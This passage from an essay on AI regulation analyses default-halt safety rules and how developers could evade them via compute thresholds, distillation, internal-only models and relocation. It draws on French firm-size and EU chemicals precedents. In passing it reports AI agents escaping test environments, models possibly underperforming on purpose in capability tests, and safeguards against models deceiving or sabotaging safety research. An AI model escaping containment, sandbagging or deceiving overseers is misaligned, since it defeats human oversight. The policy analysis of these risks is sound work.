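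Nuclear regulation suggests a way to keep some of the incentive. ONR sets a strict target and a weaker one. An operator that meets only the weaker one can still get permission if it shows that the cost of further improvements would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. At Hunterston, ONR gave permission for only months at a time. An AI assessor could similarly accept a safety case for a limited use, such as research inside a secure environment or access for a few hundred vetted customers, and ask for stronger evidence before wider release. The developer would gain something from each improvement, and the limited use would produce evidence for the next case.

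The payoff model's invented figures show how much difference this could make. If full release is worth 100 and real safety work costs 20 but gives only a 5 per cent chance of winning it, the developer loses 15 on average. Suppose the assessor also offers a limited release worth 30, and the same work gives the developer an 80 per cent chance of getting it. The expected return from limited release alone is 24, so the developer can expect a profit of 4 even if full release never comes.

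One risk of staged permission is that a developer may treat each approval as a promise of the next. By the later stages it will have hired staff and signed up customers, and an assessor that has approved the earlier stages will find it harder to refuse. Railway certificates were useful here because they expired after five years at most and the regulator could revoke them sooner. Permission for an AI model would need a much shorter term.

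A profit of 4 is also far below the 55 that the developer would net by avoiding the rule, in the same invented figures. Staged permission would keep such a developer working on safety only if redefining its system or moving abroad were far less profitable than 55.

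## Redefining systems so that the rule does not cover them

A duty to prove safety applies only to the systems that a law covers. A developer can escape it by changing what it builds, how it organises the company or how it describes a model, and none of these changes has to reduce the risk. Not all of them are dishonest. A company that trains a smaller model because the law covers only larger ones has obeyed the law, and the smaller model may be safer.

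### What a threshold does to a company near it

Suppose a rule costs a company 20 if it trains a model with 100 or more units of computing power, and each unit earns the company 1. A model of 110 units then brings in 90 after the cost of the rule, which is less than the 99 the company would earn from a model of 99 units. Only models of more than 119 units earn more than that. Companies that would have used between 100 and 119 units therefore stay just below 100, while the rule has little effect on a company that planned to use 1,000 units, since it would still earn 980.

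A default-halt rule gives companies a stronger reason to avoid coverage than a fixed cost does, because a covered developer may lose all use of its AI model. In the payoff model, a developer that does real safety work nets 60 when the assessor is discerning, so it gains from any redesign that escapes the rule and nets more than 60. Under a disclosure law that adds 2 in paperwork, a developer that does nothing extra nets 88, so a redesign would have to net more than 88. Companies would probably work harder to escape a stricter law than they do to escape today's disclosure laws.

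### France's 50-employee line

French companies with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) uses tax records to study how companies responded. The number of companies spikes at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. About 12 per cent of companies with 49 employees reported the same number the next year, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47.

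From the shape of this distribution, the paper estimates that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. It also estimates a negative fixed cost of 0.94 of one worker's pay, which softens the step. For a company with 50 workers, the total is

50 × 0.023 − 0.94 = 0.21,

or about a fifth of an average worker's pay. A company just over the line would rather stay at 49 unless it could grow to about 59. Across the economy, the paper puts the loss at 3.4 per cent of national output, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

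These estimates assume that companies actually stayed small. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) checked this against payroll records, which companies can't easily falsify because they have to list every employee. When headcounts were recalculated from these records using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies declaring fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees tended to leave out one, those with 51 tended to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting.

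Declaring 49 employees helped companies avoid having a works council. The share of companies with one rose from about 25 to 60 per cent as declared size passed 49, because the declared figure was usually the only one that unions and staff could look up. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, add that an exact legal headcount requires contract details that neither workers nor outside unions could get. Companies faced no real penalty for a false figure on the tax form, although errors in payroll declarations brought heavy fines.

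Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much, since workers are hard to hide and France employed 2,190 inspectors. Their payroll figures showed a weaker break at 50, which they attributed partly to how the statistics office calculated full-time equivalents, and their cost estimates held up across the datasets. But the later study has better evidence on the spike because it compared two counts of the same thing. If many companies crossed the threshold without taking on the duties, its true cost is probably lower than 3.4 per cent of output.

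A company that wants 50 employees could also split itself into two subsidiaries of 25, but it would then have to keep separate accounts and would have weaker control. Garicano and colleagues found the same break among stand-alone companies, so splitting can't explain most of the break.

For AI, the misreporting matters more than the cost estimate. Like the French legal headcount, the computing power used to train a model is complicated to calculate, and outsiders seldom see the records. If a regulator relies on the developer's figure, whether the law covers a model will depend on what the developer declares. A regulator could check that figure against an equivalent of the payroll records, such as bills from the cloud company that supplied the computers, but a developer that owns its data centres may have no outside supplier.

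### Chemicals: a reversed burden with a lighter category

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, reverses the burden of proof under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply data on its hazards. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, so a company at 990 tonnes has a reason not to make or import 20 more.

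The *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1) deadlines* (2021) from Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, shows that companies and the authorities have disputed these bands. Later editions cite several appeal decisions about companies lowering their tonnage band. The 2025 edition says the latest decisions require each case to be assessed individually, not by calendar year alone. The appeals don't show how many companies hold back production to stay in a lower band, since falling demand can also reduce a company's sales.

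There is better evidence on relabelling from chemical regulation. An intermediate is a substance that a factory uses up in making another one. According to ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, companies can register intermediates with less information, but only if they make or use them under strictly controlled conditions. This is sensible because few people come into contact with a chemical that never leaves a sealed process. But it also gives companies a reason to claim that a substance is an intermediate, since registering it that way is cheaper.

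In autumn 2012 ECHA (2013) screened about 5,500 dossiers that registered substances only as intermediates. It found that 2,388, or 43 per cent, included uses that did not fit the category or were very unlikely to. After the agency wrote to 574 registrants, they updated 1,844 dossiers but turned only 39 of these into full registrations. They were updating another 107, about half of which would become full registrations. So roughly 4 per cent of the 2,388 doubtful dossiers had become or would become full registrations.

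That figure could mean that the companies had genuine intermediates and described them badly, or that they reworded their dossiers to keep reduced requirements they weren't entitled to. ECHA's *Companies should ensure that their registration dossiers for intermediates comply with REACH* describes an earlier check that fits either reading. Of the more than 400 dossiers checked, 86 per cent seemed to lack enough information to show that they met the conditions.

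Site inspections suggest that bad paperwork is weak evidence of evasion. National inspectors began a pilot project in June 2012 and, ECHA reported, found one severe breach, in which a company was not handling its intermediate under strictly controlled conditions. In the other cases, they often found the missing information on site. An AI regulator that received a poorly justified exemption claim would likewise have to examine the model before accusing the developer of evasion.

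Companies that registered in full often left gaps too. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) lists 183 new compliance checks and 168 requests for missing data in 2016. The Food Packaging Forum reports that ECHA checked 222 dossiers in 2017 and demanded more safety information for 151 of them (68 per cent). ECHA mostly checks substances that already concern it, so these rates don't apply to all dossiers. Companies that make the same substance normally register it jointly. ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025* (2026) reports that almost all of 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out broke the rules.

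These gaps last because registration comes before any serious review. ECHA checks that a dossier is complete before the company may sell, and examines the quality of a sample of dossiers later. In an action plan, the European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum share of dossiers checked in each tonnage band from 5 to 20 per cent. Suppose a missing study would cost €100,000, and a company caught without it only has to do it then. Leaving it out costs €5,000 on average if the chance of a check is 5 per cent, and €20,000 if it is 20 per cent. The company still saves money by waiting, unless it also faces a penalty.

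REACH formally puts the burden of proof on companies, but they can sell a chemical for years with weak evidence that it is safe. It is therefore milder than a default-halt rule, which would give companies more reason to look for a category like "intermediate".

### The lines in AI law

Most AI laws cover models trained with more than a set number of calculations, and often apply a financial test as well. The table lists the main thresholds, a possible way to avoid each, and the obstacles to doing so. No company is known to have used these methods to avoid the laws.

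| Law or proposal | Coverage line | Possible route round it | What limits the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk | Train less and use more computing power per answer, or keep the model internal | The European Commission can designate models below the line |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | Distil a smaller model, or develop in a company with little revenue | Later training counts towards the total, and affiliates' revenue counts too |
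| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing for one model | Use more computing power per answer | The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | "Very large" models, plus over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Build a dangerous model that is not very large | A company can't escape by having high costs and no sales |

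New York has since brought its act closer to California's by adding a revenue test, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. Developers could avoid Illinois's SB 315 in the same ways wherever it relies on the same tests. The last row comes from Baker Botts, which describes Anthropic's draft federal bill as putting that framework into legal form.

The first route is to shift computation from training a model to running it. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold, and then let it work a hundred times longer on each hard question. The model might outperform a larger one, but the extra computation doesn't count toward the threshold because it happens after training. Reinforcement learning does count, because it is a form of training.

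Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the small one takes 5 × 10²⁴. The European act's preamble counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data but does not mention the training of the large model that produced the data. The small model could therefore stay below the threshold while having much of the large one's ability. New York's original wording covered distilled models directly, though its $5 million limit created a new threshold for a company to stay under.

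A company can also call a model a modification of an older one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, an outside company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the outside company could use another 9 × 10²⁴ and stay below the limit. California makes this harder for a developer that builds on an earlier model, because it adds the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run.

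These techniques all have ordinary commercial uses. Distilled models are cheaper to run, and extra computation on each answer can improve results for less money than a bigger training run. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI was avoiding a threshold. To show avoidance, someone would need internal documents, or models clustered just below a threshold for no engineering reason.

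The leading developers can't plausibly shrink below these thresholds, since OpenAI and Anthropic earn many times $500 million a year. They therefore have little to gain from disputing that a law covers the company, and more from disputing which of their models a duty covers and what triggers it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most duties for general-purpose models under the European rules apply once a developer places a model on the market. The rules exclude research, testing and development before that point. The act's preamble adds that a developer's own model does not count as marketed if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps engineers design its successor might fit this description, though a lawyer could argue that it is essential to the products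 that follow.

Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, examined the gap in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments. He concluded that the act generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before release, so the rules may not apply at all to incidents during such tests. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't fill the gap, because it applies to designated platforms and search engines and has limited reach over a model that isn't part of one.

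Lawmakers excluded research models because most never reach the public, and a duty to justify each one would burden universities and small companies. The exclusion is based on the assumption that a model does little harm before anybody can buy it. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, which makes that assumption hard to defend for the most capable models.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments. It doesn't require them to get anyone's approval before internal use begins. Anthropic's bill would let the government act against a model's use as well as its release, but the government would have to justify doing so.

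A developer that earns money only from customers loses nearly all of a model's value by keeping it internal, but one that can use the model to speed up its own research loses much less. In the payoff model, internal use becomes the better choice once it is worth more than 60. A halt that applied only to release would then encourage the developer to use its most capable model internally, where outsiders see the least of it.

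The developer could also combine two routes by keeping a large model inside the company and selling a small one distilled from it. In Europe, the rule might then cover neither model, because the large one would not be on the market and the small one could fall below the computing threshold. The Commission could still designate the small model, but would first have to learn how capable the model was. A halt on release may be the better way to encourage alignment research, but developers could avoid it by delaying release unless a matching rule covered internal use.

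### Whether GPT-4.1 needed a safety report

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a major model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. No law required a system card at the time.

For *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policy, and the company pointed to two documents. Its Preparedness Framework covered new deployments with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addressed. A 2023 post on governance limited OpenAI's safety testing priorities to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier".

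On that explanation, GPT-4.1 needed no new report because it brought no new severe danger. This position is coherent, and repeating a full assessment for every small update would be wasteful. But the 2023 wording would make a poor legal definition. A rule that covers only models stronger than anything on the market would never cover a developer in second place, however dangerous its models became. A model that would have needed a report in January might not need one in June if a rival had released a stronger one in between.

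CyberScoop reported on tests by SplxAI, which sells tests that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. In over 1,000 simulated cases with a financial-advice chatbot, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. These failures are far less serious than the severe harms in OpenAI's framework, and GPT-4.1 did better after SplxAI's researchers spent four or five hours writing new instructions for it. The tests show that an update can behave less safely than the model it replaces, but not that GPT-4.1 had crossed a dangerous threshold.

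OpenAI did publish some results a month later. *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that the model scored 0.96 on resisting human-written jailbreaks and 0.23 on a harder academic test, according to OpenAI's new Safety Evaluations Hub. A full report would have explained more about how OpenAI judged the risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in an X post quoted by CyberScoop that people could reasonably disagree about testing fine-tuned models, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment.

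There is no public evidence that OpenAI called the model "not frontier" to avoid the report. But the case shows that whether a developer has to produce a report can depend on a definition that the developer both writes and applies.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards

A second dispute arose after SB 53 had made such definitions legally important. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Its system card describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

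The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then skipped safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that these were protections against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The dispute does not concern protections against human hackers, which OpenAI did add. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

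OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and required the extra safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

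Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a weaker predecessor had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remained unproven.

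OpenAI couldn't establish whether the model had High hacking ability, but assumed that it did. It couldn't measure autonomy definitively either, but there it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short. OpenAI may have had better evidence on autonomy, so the difference doesn't prove bad faith. But when the tests are poor, whoever has to prove that a safeguard applies will often fail. If a law required developers to prove that a system is safe, but not that it falls outside the rule, they would have good reason to argue that the rule doesn't cover their systems.

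Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A regulator could treat safety frameworks the same way, which would have given OpenAI a reason to clarify the wording early. The drawback is that developers might promise less, as they might under SB 53's penalties.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws should cover large developers, whatever the size of their individual models. A law could apply once a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount. They criticise SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, for its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, because cheaper computing would eventually have brought models far behind the frontier under the bill. The bill's sponsors later added a minimum training cost of $100 million.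 Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it.

Their approach of regulating companies rather than models blocks several of these ways to avoid the rule. A covered company stays covered even if it distils a model, calls it a modification or never releases it. The law could also deal with matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. They expect five to ten American companies to be at the frontier, few enough for a regulator to know each well.

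A developer could also avoid a spending threshold by moving research into a separate company, renting finished models from a partner or booking the cost of computing under another part of the business. California's rule on affiliates limits some of this, but it may not cover two companies that cooperate closely without common ownership. A harder case is a small company that spends a few million dollars to turn somebody else's powerful model into a dangerous one, since a law that covers only big spenders would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want company-based rules to be the only ones, so a government could keep a rule for individual models to cover such cases.

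Deciding that a rule covers a company also doesn't determine what the company must prove about each system. OpenAI was clearly a large developer when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but that didn't settle which safeguards the model needed.

### Using dangerous abilities as the trigger

A law could instead impose duties once a model develops a dangerous capability, however the developer built it. In its December 2025 review, METR found similar capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company safety policies. SB 53 requires large developers to define and assess their own thresholds, and the European code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

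Basing the rule on what a model can do deals with distillation and extra inference, because a capability test ignores how much computing went into the model. But the regulator has to test a model before knowing whether the rule applies, and a developer that wants a low result can test half-heartedly, for example by giving the model poor tools or too little time. The model might also underperform on purpose.

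A rule can also miss dangerous models because of what it compares them with. Suppose it covers any model that helps a novice much more than existing tools do. If existing tools include last year's models, each new model may add only a little help, and successive models could eventually enable a novice to build a weapon without any of them crossing the threshold. OpenAI's framework prevents this for biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a baseline that has no generative AI. A law should fix its baseline in the same way.

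Lawmakers also have to choose between numerical and descriptive triggers. METR notes that the developers xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. A score threshold is easy to check, but a developer can keep a model just under it, as French companies did with their declared headcounts. A descriptive trigger such as "significantly help" has no exact number to stay under, but its meaning is easier to dispute.

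### Anti-avoidance clauses

Lawmakers could write clauses against particular ways of avoiding the rule. They could count all the training behind a family of models, include the large model's training when a developer distils a smaller model from it, and add up the spending of companies that work together. Each clause would close a known gap, but companies could look for others. The clauses would also make the rule more complex. The French duties depended on several legal definitions of a workforce, and that complexity made misreporting harder to detect.

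A broader clause could let the authority disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the rule, as some tax laws do. Purpose is hard to prove, though, because a developer can nearly always give a good engineering reason for a smaller model or a longer delay before release. If the authority has to prove the motive, the burden of proof is back on the authority when the dispute is over whether the rule covers a system.

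The European act suggests a way to avoid that. It presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of computing poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that its model is an exception. A default-halt law could similarly cover every advanced model from a large developer, including internal ones, unless the developer shows why a particular model should be exempt. The authority would no longer have to prove a motive. The risk is that exemptions would become a loophole, as intermediates did, with developers submitting hundreds of weakly supported claims to an agency that has time to check only a few. A short list of permitted reasons, random checks and a penalty for false claims would discourage this, but the agency would still need staff who could understand the models.

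## Moving development to another jurisdiction

A developer whose model falls within a rule's definitions may try to avoid the rule by leaving the country that made it. People use "relocation" for four different things. A company can move its headquarters, managers and legal home abroad. It can stay where it is and train its models in another country's data centres. It can withhold a product from one market while still selling it in others. People also use the term when no company moves, but foreign rivals that the rule never covered gain ground while the developer waits for permission.

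### What the rule attaches to

A default-halt rule could cause any of the four, depending on its wording. Lawmakers can base the duty to prove safety on where a developer trains a model, where it sells the model, or which country its owners control it from.

| Response | Rule on training in the country | Rule on sale in the country | Rule on companies controlled from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
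| Move the company | No escape unless training moves too | No escape while it still sells there | Escape, if control really moves |
| Move training runs | Escape | No escape | No escape |
| Withhold the product | No escape | Escape, at the price of that market | No escape |
| Foreign rivals gain | Yes, if they train elsewhere | Only in other markets | Yes |

A rule that applies based on where a model is trained is the easiest to avoid by moving. In the payoff model, a developer nets 60 by doing real safety work under a discerning assessor, and 90 by doing nothing extra under the ordinary burden of proof. If moving a training run to a country that keeps the ordinary burden costs 10, the developer nets 80 and keeps all its customers. It might escape a state law without leaving the country. xAI built its large training cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's first Stargate data centre is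 in Abilene, Texas, so a Californian rule on training within the state would not cover training at either site.

A rule based on who controls a developer is harder to escape by relocating, because the owners and managers would have to move too. Anthropic already applies a similar test to its customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that the company refuses access to any business, wherever it is located, that is majority-owned by entities headquartered in restricted regions such as China. Under this policy, a Chinese company could not get access through a majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore. A safety law could use the same test, though a majority-ownership threshold would encourage investors to hold 49 per cent to avoid the law.

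### What industry did when pollution rules tightened

Economists have studied for decades whether strict environmental rules drive factories abroad. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, found statistically significant adverse effects on trade, employment, plant location and productivity in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with general trends in production. The review also found that the rules led companies to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits did not seem large enough to cover the companies' costs of complying, so companies could still have a reason to move.

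Two American studies estimated how air pollution rules affect where industry operates. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, estimated that amendments to the Clean Air Act led the multinationals they affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, compared American counties under strict and lenient air rules between 1972 and 1987. The strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the lenient ones. That figure can count a job twice if it moved from a strict county to a lenient one, but those are the moves a state lawmaker would worry about. A company that moves to another county or state keeps its currency, its national customers and most of its suppliers.

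Later work on Europe's carbon market is more reassuring. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the system cut carbon emissions by 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012 and had either insignificant or positive effects on companies' economic results. But governments gave away most of the permits in those years, so it cost companies little to stay.

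The obvious reason for such small effects is that pollution control is usually a small part of a company's costs. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) gives another reason, finding that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tend to be the hardest to move. A steelworks, for example, is expensive to rebuild, and its product is heavy to transport.

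I expect a default halt on training to move more activity to other jurisdictions than pollution rules did, though nobody has measured this. A pollution rule raises the cost of production, while a developer refused permission under a default halt loses the whole value of its model. AI models also cost almost nothing to ship across borders.

### What holds an AI developer in place

The offshore safety regime had an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because an oil company can't move a North Sea field to another country. The company must satisfy the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), or leave the oil in the ground. Drilling rigs can move, however, and one owner stopped offering its rig in Britain after HSE raised objections.

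A trained model is easier to move than a rig because its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are stored in a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send abroad in about 13 minutes. The engineers needn't move with the model, because they can run a training job from another continent. Chinese developers already rent advanced American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, a loophole that NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes as hard for Washington to close.

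It is also becoming harder to say where a developer trains a model. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026, while the share used for later training rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. Developers can probably spread the later stages over several sites more easily than pretraining, since much of that work consists of many copies of a model attempting tasks separately. A law that covered only the pretraining site would miss most of the training.

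Access to chips limits where developers can move more than anything else does. The best chips are scarce, and the United States controls their export, so it influences which countries have enough for a developer to move there. A developer therefore can't simply choose the country with the weakest safety law. Cheap electricity doesn't make up for a lack of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it can't turn the extra power into useful computing without more advanced chips and memory. If the United States wanted to stop developers from moving abroad to avoid a safety rule, it could make the same rule a condition of exporting chips. It has used export controls against developers before, when it shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

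Export controls would do less to stop a move to a friendly country. Britain, for example, has Google DeepMind's headquarters and offices of other leading developers, so an American company moving there would find experienced staff.

The evidence on staff comes mostly from China. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. Qian says that leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of the American level, and that shortages of computing power leave researchers there less free to try new ideas. Those researchers therefore had good reasons to stay other than attachment to a place. If a halt left them without frontier models to work on, they might follow the work abroad.

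Customers give a developer a reason not to move only if the rule covers sales. Investors could press a company to leave if waiting for approval cost them money. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But that delay was short and voluntary, and other news may have moved the price, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react if a regulator refused approval indefinitely.

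### What companies did in Europe and California

Technology companies have withheld AI products from the European Union. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its difficulty was with privacy law and training on Europeans' data, and it continued to offer text-only models there. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and introduced them in spring 2025. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU about four months after its American launch, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions.

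These cases show that a company can cut off one large market while selling the same technology elsewhere. Most of the withheld products eventually arrived, which suggests that a company may withhold a product to gain time or pressure lawmakers without intending to give up the market. None of the companies blamed a duty to prove that a model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, so the cases can't show how developers would respond to such a duty.

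Italy came closer to a default halt. At the end of March 2023, its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form that let people refuse to have their personal data used in training. OpenAI could have given up Italy with little loss to its worldwide business, but it complied. However, the regulator had asked for things that OpenAI knew how to build in a month, and nobody could say that about a safety case for a model with dangerous abilities.

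Developers' threats to leave a jurisdiction have been less reliable evidence of how they respond to regulation than their decisions to withhold products from it. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

OpenAI gave a similar warning about California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the argument made no sense because the bill would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He was right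 about the legal incentive, since a company that left but still wanted Californian customers would have remained covered. People might still have left because they disliked the law or feared the next one, but this was never tested because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

California then passed SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence against the warning that developers would leave, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Companies' conduct in 2026 is also a poor test, because the United States had no law that year that halted development by default. When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, they did so voluntarily, so they could end the delay without relocating.

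### Whether a halt would hand the lead to China

The most influential argument against an American halt concerns rivals who never move. It runs as follows:

1. A halt would bind American developers but not Chinese ones.
2. Chinese developers would keep advancing while it lasted.
3. The American lead is short enough for them to overtake.
4. A world in which China leads in AI would be more dangerous than one in which American developers carry on.

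President Trump makes a version of this case, arguing that the United States can't afford to lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

Amodei accepts much of this. He writes in his November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build later ones could therefore use up between a sixth and a half of the lead, if Chinese developers were not delayed too. Freedom Bunker (2026), reposting a ZeroHedge article, complains that his law would bind only American companies. It adds that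 Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November, is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence, and most estimates put the gap at over six months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI development by less than the lead over China while extending that lead. Companies in democracies would coordinate their pace, and the United States would seek cooperation with China without loosening export controls. In November he asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. He also wants better protection for model weights and stricter measures against distillation by Chinese companies.

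He expects such steps to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who calls it contradictory to seek a country's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The newspaper has its own interest in the dispute, but the objection has some merit because measures that widen the lead may also make China less willing to slow down. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competition.

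Other writers think the second step of the argument is wrong, because Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese developers distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training materials cheaply once they are no longer new. If American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

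This reply works better for a halt on release than for a halt on training. A halt on release preserves the lead because American developers keep improving their models internally. But a government worried about models escaping during training would want to stop that work too. ChinaTalk predicts that restrictions on development itself would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

The American lead in computing power gives developers some room to slow down. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American developers have 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese developers, worth about 13 months of progress before accounting for distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. On that estimate, giving up half their computing power would set American companies back about three months.

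Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a smaller national advantage of nine to one and still finds that the US has room to slow down. He estimates that a leading American developer with about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart could do research 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of its advantage in computing power. If it gave up half its computing power, that advantage would fall to 1.75, and it would still work about 1.3 times as fast. He also points out that accidents, failed runs and forced pauses delay research, so careful developers might lose little time overall.

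These calculations assume that a developer slows down, but a default halt can stop it altogether. An American company barred from training gets no benefit from its extra chips in that training run. The halt also has no fixed length. EDF waited more than two years to restart its cracked reactor at Hunterston, longer than any of these estimates of the lead, and an AI developer might wait as long if nobody knew how to write an acceptable safety case. Chinese competition is therefore a weak argument against a delay of a few months but a much stronger one against a strict halt on all training, unless China agreed to a similar halt.

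The fourth step depends on political as well as technical judgement. A dangerous model could do great harm whoever builds it, and a lead doesn't protect anyone from a model that its own developer can't control. Several people in Washington told Qian that they would be more comfortable with slowing down if the United States were further ahead, but none could say how far ahead would be enough. If they would always want a larger lead, the argument rules out ever halting development for safety.

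### Whether a large market can export its rule

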